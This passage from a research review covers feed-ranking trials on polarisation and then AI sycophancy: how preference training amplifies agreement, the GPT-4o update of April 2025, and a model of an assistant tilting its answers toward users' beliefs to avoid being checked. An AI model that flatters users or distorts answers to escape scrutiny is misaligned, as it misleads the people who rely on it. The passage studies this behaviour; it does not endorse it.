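The most direct evidence comes from trials that randomly change people's feeds and later ask how they feel about the other party. Academics working with Meta ran three such trials around the 2020 US election. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, replaced the ranked feeds on Facebook and Instagram with newest-first feeds. *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023) describes a trial that removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, cut the content people saw from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups by about a third. Later trials on X, by Piccardi and colleagues and by Gauthier and colleagues, ran without the company's help.

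| Study | Change to the feed | Participants | Duration | Effect on dislike of the other party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Newest-first order on Facebook and Instagram | About 23,000 and 21,000 | 3 months | None detected |
| *Reshares on social media amplify political news* | No reshared posts on Facebook | About 23,000 | 3 months | None detected |
| Nyhan and colleagues | A third less from like-minded sources on Facebook | 23,377 | 3 months | None detected |
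| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile posts moved down on X | 727 | 7 days, after 3 days of baseline | 2.1 degrees warmer |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile posts added on X | 529 | 7 days, after 3 days of baseline | 2.5 degrees colder |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X's ranking switched on | 1,206 | 7 weeks | None detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X's ranking switched off | 3,759 | 7 weeks | None detected |

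The Facebook results are precise, and Cunningham's *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?* puts the effect on affective polarisation in all three trials at less than 0.03 standard deviations. If a standard deviation is 20 points on the 100-point scale, that is less than 0.6 points. Nyhan and colleagues also found no measurable change in how extreme people's views were or whether they believed false claims. Meta could not block publication, and the lead academics had the final say over the analysis.

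Without reshares, participants saw less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources, but they also knew less about the news. A change that removes bad information can therefore also leave people with fewer facts in common.

Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension in which a language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. The extension treated a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of them. In one experiment it pushed these posts far down the feed, and in the other it inserted extra ones from the participant's own side. After a week, participants rated their feelings towards the other party on a "thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The researchers calculated that the effects equalled about three years of the long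 rise in American partisan hostility.

These effects are small and uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of moving hostile posts down runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the data are compatible with almost no effect or with twice the estimate. But in the other experiment, moving hostile posts up had an opposite effect of similar size, which makes chance a less likely explanation. About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so few can have been trying to give the answers the researchers wanted. Participants who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but this difference had disappeared by the final survey.

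The difference in treatment size probably explains much of the contrast with the Facebook results. Nyhan and colleagues chose posts by who had shared them, so uncivil content fell only from 3.15% to 2.81% of views. Piccardi and colleagues removed about nine-tenths of the hostile posts, which initially made up about 11% of the feed. They had also selected people who saw a fair amount of politics on X, whereas politics made up about 7% of what the typical Facebook user saw.

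Piccardi and colleagues' trial tests the effect of hostile posts rather than of engagement ranking. People who follow angry accounts will see angry posts in a newest-first feed too. If removing nearly all such posts for a week warms feelings by 2 degrees, replacing the ranker would presumably do less over the same period. The intervention did not significantly change time spent or rates of liking and reposting, though those rates fell slightly. Platforms may therefore be able to make feeds less hostile at little commercial cost, which was the aim of *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026).

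For seven weeks in the summer of 2023, Gauthier and colleagues paid X users to stay on a randomly assigned feed, either X's own ranked feed or its newest-first one. Among those who had previously used the newest-first feed, switching to the ranked one moved opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, these users gave higher priority to issues such as crime and immigration. Switching the ranking off did not move opinions back.

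Gauthier and colleagues propose that the ranker changed whom people followed. People who switched to it became more likely to follow conservative activists, whose posts would still reach them in a newest-first feed. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because people who had chosen the newest-first feed may also differ in ways the researchers could not measure. If it is right, trials that switch a ranker off will miss effects it has already had.

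This could explain why political opinions did not change in the Facebook trial of a newest-first feed. It is a weaker explanation for the result on hostility, because switching on X's ranking for seven weeks did not raise affective polarisation (dislike of the other party) either. The ranking did change what people thought about Ukraine and Donald Trump's legal troubles.

### The dispute over Facebook's emergency measures

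Another problem with the trial of a newest-first feed on Facebook is that Meta altered the ranked feed that served as the control condition. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) points out that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to its ranking around the 2020 election to limit false claims of voter fraud. Guess and colleagues did not report these changes. According to Courthouse News, the trial's independent observer said that Facebook had announced them publicly but that the researchers had not widely discussed them.

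Guess and colleagues found that untrustworthy content made up a 41% smaller share of the ranked feed than of the newest-first feed. Using other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that untrustworthy sources' share of news views on Facebook fell by about 24% after election day. The emergency measures may therefore explain much of the ranked feed's apparent advantage. But the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently, and the dates of the trial and the measures only partly overlap.

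Bagchi and colleagues did not measure attitudes, so they did not show that an ordinary ranked feed would have increased polarisation. But if Meta had already removed some of the most inflammatory material, the trial compared a newest-first feed with an unusually mild ranked one. The same limitation applies to Nyhan and colleagues' trial, which measured attitudes after the election. The results are good evidence about Facebook in late 2020, but weaker evidence about how it works in an ordinary month.

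### What trials on individuals can miss

Even a trial with a perfect control condition measures only what happens to one person when that person's feed changes and everyone else's stays the same. When a company changes its ranking algorithm, it also changes the feeds of that person's friends, relatives and favourite commentators.

Suppose a calmer feed directly reduces a person's hostility by 0.03 standard deviations, and that people also pick up half of any change in the average hostility of those around them. A trial on scattered individuals would find an effect of 0.03, because the people around each participant have not changed. If everyone got the calmer feed, the total reduction *T* would satisfy

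*T* = 0.03 + 0.5*T*

so *T* would be 0.06. If people picked up nine-tenths of the change around them, *T* would be 0.3, ten times what the trial found. These fractions are invented, and trials of this kind cannot measure the real one.

Such an effect could spread through changes in what people write. When Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues hid toxic posts from users, those users' own posts and comments became about 30% less toxic on Facebook and 25% less toxic on Twitter. Their friends presumably saw some of these milder posts, but the researchers measured only the effects on participants.

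Professional creators have even less reason to respond to a trial. Facebook had 231 million monthly users in the United States in 2020. About half of Nyhan and colleagues' 23,377 participants received the altered feed, or roughly one American user in 20,000. The owner of a page that relied on outrage would not have noticed the change in traffic. If Facebook stopped rewarding outrage in everyone's feed, the owner might change the page's tone or close it, and politicians and newspapers that compete for the same attention might adjust as well.

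Trials of ranking may also leave other parts of the platform unchanged. In a letter to *Science*, Solomon Messing of New York University writes that algorithms recommending friends, pages and groups may polarise the network of relationships between users. Nyhan and colleagues say their trial could not measure the effects of years of earlier use, and they call for longer experiments and for experiments on new users. They found no sign that effects differed with how long people had been on Facebook, but everyone in their sample had already joined.

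Cunningham, a former economist and data scientist at Facebook and Twitter, has tried to estimate how much these limits matter. He describes the Facebook trials as cutting one person's exposure to political content on the platform by about 15% for six weeks. He thinks the total effect of social media is probably 10 or 20 times what such trials would measure, after roughly allowing for longer exposure, effects on friends and family, and other platforms. An effect of 0.03 standard deviations would then become 0.3 to 0.6. American affective polarisation rose by about 1.1 standard deviations over forty years. But 0.03 is the largest effect consistent with the trials, so 0.3 to 0.6 is an upper estimate, and the true effect could be zero.

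Larger changes to feeds could also have smaller effects than trials suggest. People whose feeds no longer show hostile posts may look for them elsewhere. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues' participants spent more time on other sites, possibly for this reason. In Nyhan and colleagues' trial, participants saw fewer posts from their own side but were more likely to react to the ones they did see.

### Trends across groups and countries

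If feeds have a large effect that individual trials miss, it should show up in broader trends. The sceptics' best evidence is that American polarisation does not follow the spread of social media very closely. Polarisation had been rising for about two decades before social media existed. In *Greater Internet use is not associated with faster growth in political polarization among US demographic groups* (2017), Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro found that between 1996 and 2012 polarisation grew most among the groups least likely to be online, such as people over 75.

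International trends are even harder to explain by social media alone. *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization* (2022), by the same three economists, compared twelve wealthy countries over about forty years. Polarisation rose in six of them, most of all in the United States, and fell in the other six, although Facebook and smartphones reached all twelve.

Cunningham concludes from national trends that social media probably does not account for most of the rise in political hostility in the United States. He also points out that many Americans get partisan news from cable television and talk radio. National trends are a sounder reason for doubt than the null results on Facebook, because they include effects on friends, creators and the rest of the media.

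Trends in political hostility are limited evidence about the effects of ranked feeds. Twitter introduced its ranked feed only in 2016, so figures that stop in 2012 are of little use for judging current engagement ranking. Twitter may also indirectly affect elderly people who have never been online, if they watch television hosts who pick topics from it. Differences between countries are stronger evidence against a uniform effect than against any effect at all. Ranked feeds might do more damage where there are only two large parties, or where television is already partisan.

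### From dislike to violence and weaker norms

Physical attacks are the most serious form of political hostility. In *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz (2021) studied attacks on refugees in Germany after the large arrivals of 2015. They tracked anti-refugee posts on the Facebook page of the Alternative für Deutschland, a right-wing party. In weeks with more of these posts, attacks increased more in towns with high Facebook use than in otherwise similar towns with low use.

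Müller and Schwarz looked at periods when Facebook or local internet connections failed, because towns with high Facebook use might have been more hostile to refugees anyway, or might have reacted more strongly to the same news. The link between online posts and attacks weakened during these outages, which is hard to explain if Facebook played no part. They had no direct figures for local Facebook use, so they estimated it from activity on public pages, including the German page for Nutella, whose fans have no obvious political leaning.

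Because the study compares towns, it can detect effects that spread from person to person, as well as effects on very few people. A handful of people could become violent while the average attitude barely changes, and a survey of 23,000 users would almost certainly miss them. The study does not isolate the effect of ranking, however, since a newest-first feed would also have shown the party's posts to its followers. In their work on mental health, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues cite further evidence that reducing the supply of hateful content can curb hate crimes offline.

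The wider literature is less uniform. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media and democracy* (Lorenz-Spreen et al., 2023) examined 496 articles. It found that in established democracies, greater use of digital media tended to go with lower political trust, more populism and more polarisation. In autocracies and emerging democracies, it often went with greater political participation and better access to information. Much of this evidence is correlational, and "digital media" includes far more than ranked feeds.

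Researchers also disagree about whether disliking the other party makes people less democratic. *How Affective Polarization Undermines Support for Democratic Norms* (Kingzette et al., 2021) found that Americans who were more hostile to the other side tended to support constitutional checks when their own party was out of power and oppose them when it was in power. This pattern would worry a theorist like Fearon, who holds that democracy survives only if each side would rather wait for the next election than fight. But a third factor, such as strong party loyalty, may cause both the hostility and the shifting support.

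Jan Voelkel and colleagues (2023), in *Interventions reducing affective polarization do not necessarily improve anti-democratic attitudes*, tested with more than 8,000 people whether warmer feelings towards the other party reduce anti-democratic attitudes. They used three methods that had produced warmer feelings in earlier research, including correcting mistaken beliefs about the other party's supporters. The methods did so again, but the researchers found no compelling evidence that they reduced support for partisan violence or undemocratic candidates. Anderson, Byles and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing affective polarization does not affect false news sharing or truth discernment*, also improved people's feelings about opponents without changing how willing they were to share false news.

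These experiments weaken the case for treating a shift of a few degrees on a feeling thermometer as a danger to democracy. But they changed people's feelings only briefly, which may not undo habits formed over decades. Experiments on voters' stated attitudes also would not detect any damage hostility does through politicians, who may break rules more freely when they expect their voters to hate the other side too much to punish them.

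## How training on approval produces agreement

An assistant writes its own answers instead of choosing among other people's posts, as a feed does, so its developers have to shape what it tends to write. They do this partly by rewarding answers that people approve of, and people often approve of being told they are right.

### From comparisons to a trained assistant

A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. Developers then fine-tune it on examples of good answers so that it responds to questions instead of continuing them. Preference training usually comes next.

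It begins with people comparing two answers to the same prompt and picking the one they prefer. From many such choices, a second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score, or reward, that predicts which answer people will pick. In the widely used Bradley–Terry model, the prediction depends only on *d*, the reward of answer A minus the reward of answer B:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(−*d*))

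Here exp(*x*) means the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*. If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. A difference of 0.5 makes it 62%, and a difference of 2 makes it 88%.

The assistant then writes answers of its own, the reward model scores them, and the training software adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Reward models make mistakes, particularly on answers unlike those that people compared, so developers also keep the assistant close to its starting point. Training aims for the highest possible value of

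average reward − (1/*β*) × distance from the starting model

The distance, known as the KL divergence, measures how differently the two models spread their probability over possible answers. *β* sets the optimisation pressure. When it is small, moving away from the starting model is penalised heavily and the assistant barely changes, but when it is large, the reward dominates.

Companies often hire people to compare answers, but a company with a popular product can also learn from its users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes training with several rewards at once, which reflect whether answers are correct, safe, in line with the company's written rules and liked by users. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks can supply one of these rewards. Before a release, OpenAI also runs an A/B test on a small number of users and compares their thumbs ratings, choices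 between answers and patterns of use. A preference for agreement among users can therefore affect both what the assistant learns and whether the company releases it.

### How a small tilt grows

Suppose a user asks whether muscle turns into fat when people stop exercising, and adds that they think it does. They are wrong, and the assistant can either agree or correct them. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse how preference training changes the odds. If training fully achieves its aim, the assistant's new probability of giving an answer with reward *r* is proportional to

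old probability × exp(*βr*)

If the starting model agrees 30% of the time, and agreement earns a reward of 1.0 while correction earns 0.5, the new shares are:

| | Agree | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Starting share | 30% | 70% |
| Reward | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Share × exp(*βr*) at *β* = 2 | 0.3 × 7.39 = 2.22 | 0.7 × 2.72 = 1.90 |
| New share at *β* = 2 | 54% | 46% |
| Share × exp(*βr*) at *β* = 4 | 0.3 × 54.6 = 16.4 | 0.7 × 7.39 = 5.17 |
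| New share at *β* = 4 | 76% | 24% |

A reward gap of 0.5 means that people prefer the agreeing answer only 62% of the time, yet at *β* = 4 the assistant gives it 76% of the time. The result also depends on how often the model agreed before training. A model that knows the facts well and starts out agreeing 1% of the time would agree only about 7% of the time after the same training.

In practice, rewards vary among both corrections and agreeing answers. Shapira and colleagues prove that agreement with a false belief grows exactly when the average of exp(*βr*) is higher among the starting model's agreeing answers than among its corrections. The exponential gives most weight to the highest rewards, so a few outstanding answers can determine whether agreement grows. Suppose the starting model agrees 30% of the time, and every agreeing answer gets a reward of 1. Of the corrections, 95% get 0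 and the other 5% are so clear and kind that they get 3. At *β* = 1, agreement rises to 37%. At *β* = 2, it falls to 13%, because the stronger pressure makes the excellent corrections common. If the rare excellent answers were flattering instead, stronger pressure would increase agreement.

Optimisation can only amplify a bias towards agreement that the rewards already contain, and in preference training the rewards come from people's choices. But people can choose agreeing answers most of the time without giving them a higher average reward. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, and the tenth is so fawning that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of comparisons, but their average reward is slightly lower than that of corrections, because the fawning answers must have a very low reward to lose so often.

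People who rate answers might favour agreement because it feels supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that shared mistakes matter most when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. If so, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would be a riskier source of rewards than the choices of independent raters, but the researchers did not test this.

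### What the experiments found

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement. They built prompts from trivia questions and common misconceptions, in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the assistant's answer. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections, which the researchers scored with publicly available reward models. Agreement received the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts.

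The researchers then had another model write several answers to each prompt and kept only the one with the highest reward. With more answers to choose from, agreement became more common on prompts where the rewards favoured it and less common on the others, as the theory predicts. This model also agreed more often after preference training than before it.

The 30% to 40% figure may partly reflect tone. The researchers produced the two sets of answers by instructing the model to support the user in one case and to put accuracy first in the other, and reward models may simply give higher scores to an encouraging style. The reward models were also smaller than those many companies use.

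Shapira and colleagues propose a remedy, which is to subtract a penalty *λ* from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is

*λ* = (1/*β*) × ln(average exp(*βr*) of agreeing answers ÷ average exp(*βr*) of corrections)

or zero if this is negative. In the example in the table, *λ* is 0.5 at any *β*. It brings agreement down to the same reward as correction, and the assistant goes on agreeing 30% of the time. The researchers prove that no other way of preventing an increase would change the trained assistant less.

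The penalty leaves the original 30% in place. It also requires software that can detect, during training, when a user's belief is false and an answer endorses it. This is hard when the user only hints at the belief or the answer endorses it by omission, and training may favour whatever kinds of agreement the software misses. Shapira and colleagues did not try their penalty in training, though they cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy by subtracting a similar signal when picking the best of several answers.

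### Is preference training really to blame?

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) suggests that preference training is not the main cause of sycophancy. It tested three small open models whose developers had released copies from each stage of training, measuring whether each copy abandoned correct answers under pressure, echoed users' opinions and flattered people who asked for advice. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The models were already at least 92% as sycophantic just before that stage as they were just after it. One model's biggest increase on the opinion test came after preference training, in a stage that rewards answers a computer can check.

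This is consistent with the theorem, which gives only the direction of the change; its size depends on the rewards and the pressure. But it does count against the common view that human raters taught these assistants to flatter. Yang and colleagues point instead to the fine-tuning stage, in which the models saw between 7 and 43 times as many examples as in preference training. Many of those examples were written by larger commercial models that had themselves been through preference training. Some of the flattery may therefore have come from people's approval through the larger models, which Yang and colleagues could not rule out.

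People also favour agreement less than one might expect. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three large collections of human comparisons. When two answers differed in how agreeable they were, people picked the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in both Anthropic's collection and Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote on answers. The figure was about 52% in Community Alignment, which draws on people in five countries.

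The 59% preference for agreement is close to the 62% in the worked example, so it could matter under enough training pressure. However, it was often strongest when the user was right. The collections differed most when users were wrong. On mistaken claims about morals or relationships, agreement led by 23 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and trailed by 2 in Community Alignment. Developers can therefore probably reduce the preference for agreement by carefully choosing who judges the answers and what they ask those people to judge.

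Training with an AI judge instead of people can still produce inappropriate agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with AI judges, and it agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often when the judges' instructions emphasised values such as supportiveness and social harmony than when they played those values down. The researchers had picked values that seemed likely to cause trouble, so other instructions may do less harm. Placing a matching profile of the user before the question had a larger effect, raising inappropriate agreement by 7 points across 14 models without any training.

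### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The update was meant to make better use of user feedback, memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. It included a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

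OpenAI first wrote, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a longer account on 2 May, it added that the changes had together weakened the primary reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary reward scores correction 0.5 higher than agreement, while the thumbs reward scores agreement 1.0 higher than correction. If the thumbs reward makes up 20% of the total and the primary reward makes up the rest, correction leads by 0.2. At 40%, agreement leads by 0.1, and further training makes the assistant more agreeable. OpenAI described its diagnosis as an early assessment, and neither account reports a test of the thumbs reward by itself, so how much that reward contributed is uncertain.

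OpenAI's automated tests had generally looked good before the release. The A/B test measured whether users liked the new model, and they seemed to. Nothing in the release process measured sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the test results and released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

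OpenAI then promised to hold back models with behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when A/B tests look good. It also began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process, and said it would give more weight to hands-on testing and consider trials with volunteers.

It planned to weight long-term satisfaction heavily in training. This should help when users eventually learn the advice was bad. But someone who never rings his sister because a chatbot assured him he was right may stay satisfied for years.

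### Agreement as a way to avoid scrutiny

Companies might still have a reason to make AI sycophantic even if approval were taken out of training. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) presents an economic model in which a company gains from telling users roughly what they already believe, even though agreement itself earns nothing.

The company advertises how well its assistant does at, say, advanced mathematics. A user who asks what her house is worth doesn't know whether the assistant is as reliable on property, so she judges it by its answers. Suppose she thinks the house is worth $300,000, while the assistant's evidence suggests $400,000. An assistant as reliable on property as it is advertised to be at mathematics might give its evidence a weight of 0.97 and her estimate a weight of 0.03, and answer $397,000. A weaker assistant, whose evidence deserves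 a weight of only 0.3, would honestly answer $330,000.

Staying close to the user's guess is therefore a sign of a weaker assistant, so a company that wants the weaker assistant to look reliable should exaggerate. With these weights, its best answer is about $354,000 if the user never checks and $336,000 if she checks a quarter of all answers, regardless of what they are. If she checks every answer, it is still $332,000.

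The result can reverse if she mostly checks answers that surprise her. A check tends to hurt the weaker assistant, even an honest one, because its estimates are usually further from the truth. She checks answers near her existing belief less often, which makes them more valuable to the company. In Cheng and Reshidi's numerical example, the chance of a check is zero for an answer that matches her belief and rises towards 25% for surprising ones. The company's best policy then moves about 85% of answers closer to her belief than the evidence warrants. It exaggerates the rest, which are surprising enough that the chance of a check has levelled off.

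Cheng and Reshidi also prove that complete honesty is never the company's best policy, however users check. The penalty for an exposed distortion grows with the square of its size, so some slight distortion always gains the company more than it loses. The best level of sycophancy for the company depends on the topic. Sycophancy disappears where the assistant is nearly as good as advertised, because there is little to hide. It also disappears where the assistant knows almost nothing, because its honest answers would all be so close to users' beliefs that they would reveal how little it knows.

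The 85% figure depends on the advertised assistant being almost perfect. With those numbers, about half of all checks on honest answers would cut the user's estimated odds of having the advertised assistant by a factor of 30 or more, and about a third would cut them by a factor of more than 10,000. Few real users would draw such drastic conclusions from one check. The model also assumes that users know how the company has set its assistant to report, and Cheng and Reshidi present no evidence that any company behaves this way. However, a company could end up with the same behaviour unintentionally if users leave after catching errors and the company keeps whichever version loses the fewest users.

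### Whether newer models agree less

Developers have largely solved the simplest form of the problem. According to *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), leading models fail at or near 0% of the time on older tests, such as whether they accept a question's false premise. Personal disputes are harder. In the same paper, models given both parties' versions of a quarrel cleared both of blame 60% to 80% of the time with one way of prompting, though the sample was only ten prompts.

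In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic reported that sycophancy had "markedly improved" since Sonnet 4.6, but that overly discouraging, dismissive or moralising replies had become slightly more common. In an earlier study that Willison (2026) quotes, Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance.

Comparisons over time are less encouraging. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) found that sycophancy in Google's Gemini models rose between generations 2.0 and 2.5, then returned to about its earlier level in 3.0. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared 102 models from 17 companies by counting the points they made for and against what the user had in mind. Every model leaned towards the user, and there was no trend by release date. A Russian news report by Gubailovsky (2026), *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают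 ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, describes a Stanford study which found that nearly half of the known weaknesses of language models had disappeared but three had grown, including sycophancy.

These studies measure different things, so they can all be right. A model that no longer accepts false facts may still give way when a user keeps insisting. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models in ten-turn conversations in which a simulated user kept pressing for a favoured answer. The models failed in between 26% (Grok 4.6) and 64% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of these conversations. The researchers designed the conversations to provoke sycophancy, so the rates in everyday use are probably lower. In 94% of the failures, the sycophantic passage came after the first reply, so a single-question test would have missed it.

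A system prompt that told the models to put accuracy first cut the failure rate from 64% to 7% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and from 27% to 3% for GPT-6 Astra. But the models also became colder. In separate conversations that tested whether the models acknowledged users' feelings and circumstances, Gemini's failure rate rose from 5.5% to 42% and Astra's from 1% to 16%.

Pulipaka and colleagues then wrote a prompt that asked for warmth as well as firmness. With this prompt, Gemini's sycophancy rate was 25% and Astra's was 8%, and neither model was colder than at the start. The researchers tuned the prompt to their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere.

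## What agreeable assistants do to judgement and conduct

An assistant's flattery does little harm if users ignore it, so researchers have tested whether sycophantic answers change how users judge themselves, what they believe and what they decide. When an assistant tells people they behaved well in a quarrel, they become surer that they did. But in a broad experiment on decisions, advice from a sycophantic assistant brought people with opposite inclinations closer together, which most experts had not expected.

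### How often assistants take the user's side

Cheng and colleagues ran their experiment on real quarrels as part of a larger project. Between March and August 2025, they tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, to see how often each endorsed what a user had done or planned to do.

The study began with 3,027 requests for personal advice that Reddit users or professional columnists had already answered. A language model classified each answer, human or AI, by whether it explicitly endorsed the user's action, explicitly did not endorse it, or took no clear position. Among answers with a clear position, 39% of the human ones endorsed the action. The tested models averaged 87%, ranging from 77% to 94%.

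On the advice requests, the models endorsed users' actions more than twice as often as people did, a gap of 48 percentage points. The published summary gives the figure as 49% and says that AI endorsed users' actions "49% more often" than humans did, but the figure is in percentage points. A 49% increase would be a rise from 39% to only about 58%. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* likewise told readers that a model is 49 percent more likely than a human to affirm their view.

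These rates leave out most of the answers, because most took no clear position. When those answers are included, using the detailed counts in an earlier version of Cheng and colleagues' paper, people endorsed the user's action 12% of the time and objected 19% of the time. GPT-5 endorsed it 39% of the time and objected 4% of the time. The assistants differed from people most consistently in how rarely they told users they were wrong. None of the 11 models objected in more than about 7% of its answers, although two of the smaller ones endorsed users about as rarely as people did.

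Cheng and colleagues also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong. The models cleared the poster 51% of the time on average. One person had left bags of rubbish on a tree branch in a park without bins, and GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable". Random guessing would also clear about half the posters, so this figure could partly reflect poor moral judgement rather than a bias towards the user. The last test used 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, including deceit and lawbreaking. When the models took a clear position, they endorsed the act 47% of the time on average, ranging from 22% for Qwen to 71% for DeepSeek.

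### What a single conversation changes

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, 1,605 participants imagined being the person at fault in a Reddit dispute. In one dispute, a man tells his family at Christmas that his wife is pregnant, although his brother's wife has just had a miscarriage. Participants read a reply that either endorsed the man's conduct or sided with the Reddit users who had criticised it. The third experiment was the one on real quarrels.

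All the participants rated how right they had been, and how willing they were to make amends, on scales from 1 to 7. In the two experiments with imagined disputes, endorsement raised ratings of being right by 2.0 and 1.5 points, and lowered willingness to make amends by 1.5 and 1.0 points. With real conflicts, the effects on the two ratings were 1.0 and 0.5 points respectively (the 25% and 10% reported earlier), probably smaller because people already have firm views about their own quarrels.

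Participants rated the endorsing chatbot as more competent and more honest, by 6% to 9%. Its tone made no detectable difference to how they judged the dispute. People who thought a human had written the reply trusted it more, but it influenced them no more than a reply labelled as AI. Labelling replies as AI or making their tone less warm would therefore probably not protect users much. It may matter more that the endorsing chatbot mentioned the other person's point of view in fewer than 10% of its messages, much less often than the disapproving one did.

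How much of this is due to sycophancy depends on the comparison. Cheng and colleagues had instructed the disapproving chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", and had asked for ambiguous conflicts, in which a reasonable person might side with either party. Some participants may therefore have apologised for things that were not their fault.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 1,099 people use either a sycophantic assistant or a neutral one, which offered several perspectives, to consider conflicts with other people. After one conversation, the sycophantic group did not blame the other person more, and were no worse at taking that person's perspective. This can be consistent with what Cheng and colleagues found, because people can feel more in the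 right without blaming someone else more. But the neutral assistant was a milder comparison than theirs, so the results suggest that disapproval from their comparison assistant accounts for some of the difference they found.

Sycophancy can also harden political opinions. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the first, in which 1,083 Americans talked briefly with GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with a version that validated their views, another with one that questioned them, and a third with the standard model. A control group talked about owning cats and dogs.

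The validating chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and the questioning ones did the opposite. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* reports that standard models had no detectable effect. So the experiments show how a more sycophantic product could affect political opinions, not that the tested products were already affecting them.

Rathje and colleagues also separated the effects of praise and information. One-sided facts did most to make attitudes more extreme, while validation did most to make the conversation enjoyable. An assistant that never praises its users could therefore still entrench their opinions. People were also bad at spotting the problem, since they considered the validating chatbots unbiased and the questioning ones highly biased.

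### Thirty decisions with and without AI

None of this shows whether people who consult an ordinary, somewhat sycophantic assistant make worse decisions than they would alone. The economists John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann tested this in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. In March 2026 they gave about 1,500 American adults ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how much of $3 to send to a stranger, how to split money between savings and a share fund, and how much tax somebody owed. Most of the decisions affected participants' earnings.

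Participants first said which way they were leaning. For some decisions, they then made their choice. For others, before choosing, they talked for about three minutes with an assistant that ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. The assistant either resembled ChatGPT or had extra instructions to make users feel confident in their leaning.

The ordinary version was already sycophantic, and 62% of the considerations it raised favoured the user's leaning. Yet the two camps moved closer together after talking to it, though they might have moved apart if people had taken these one-sided arguments at face value. Their average choices were 1.03 standard deviations apart without AI and about 0.81 apart after a talk with the ordinary assistant. Each camp had moved roughly a tenth of a standard deviation towards the other.

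In the extra-sycophantic version, 77% of considerations favoured the user's leaning, and the gap between people was about the same as with no AI. The added sycophancy therefore cancelled most of the benefit of the advice, but it did not widen the gap beyond what it was without AI.

The estimated gap between the camps narrowed for 25 of the 30 decisions, though the evidence was reasonably strong for only 10. Evidence of widening was comparably strong for only one decision, how much to pay for two bags of coffee. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, and 82% predicted that the advice would widen the gap. The respondents had just been asked about sycophancy, which may have made them more pessimistic.

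People can converge on a bad choice, but the ordinary assistant also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on decisions that had a correct answer. Participants became more confident too, including about matters of taste or values, where nobody could check whether the confidence was justified.

### How slanted advice can still inform

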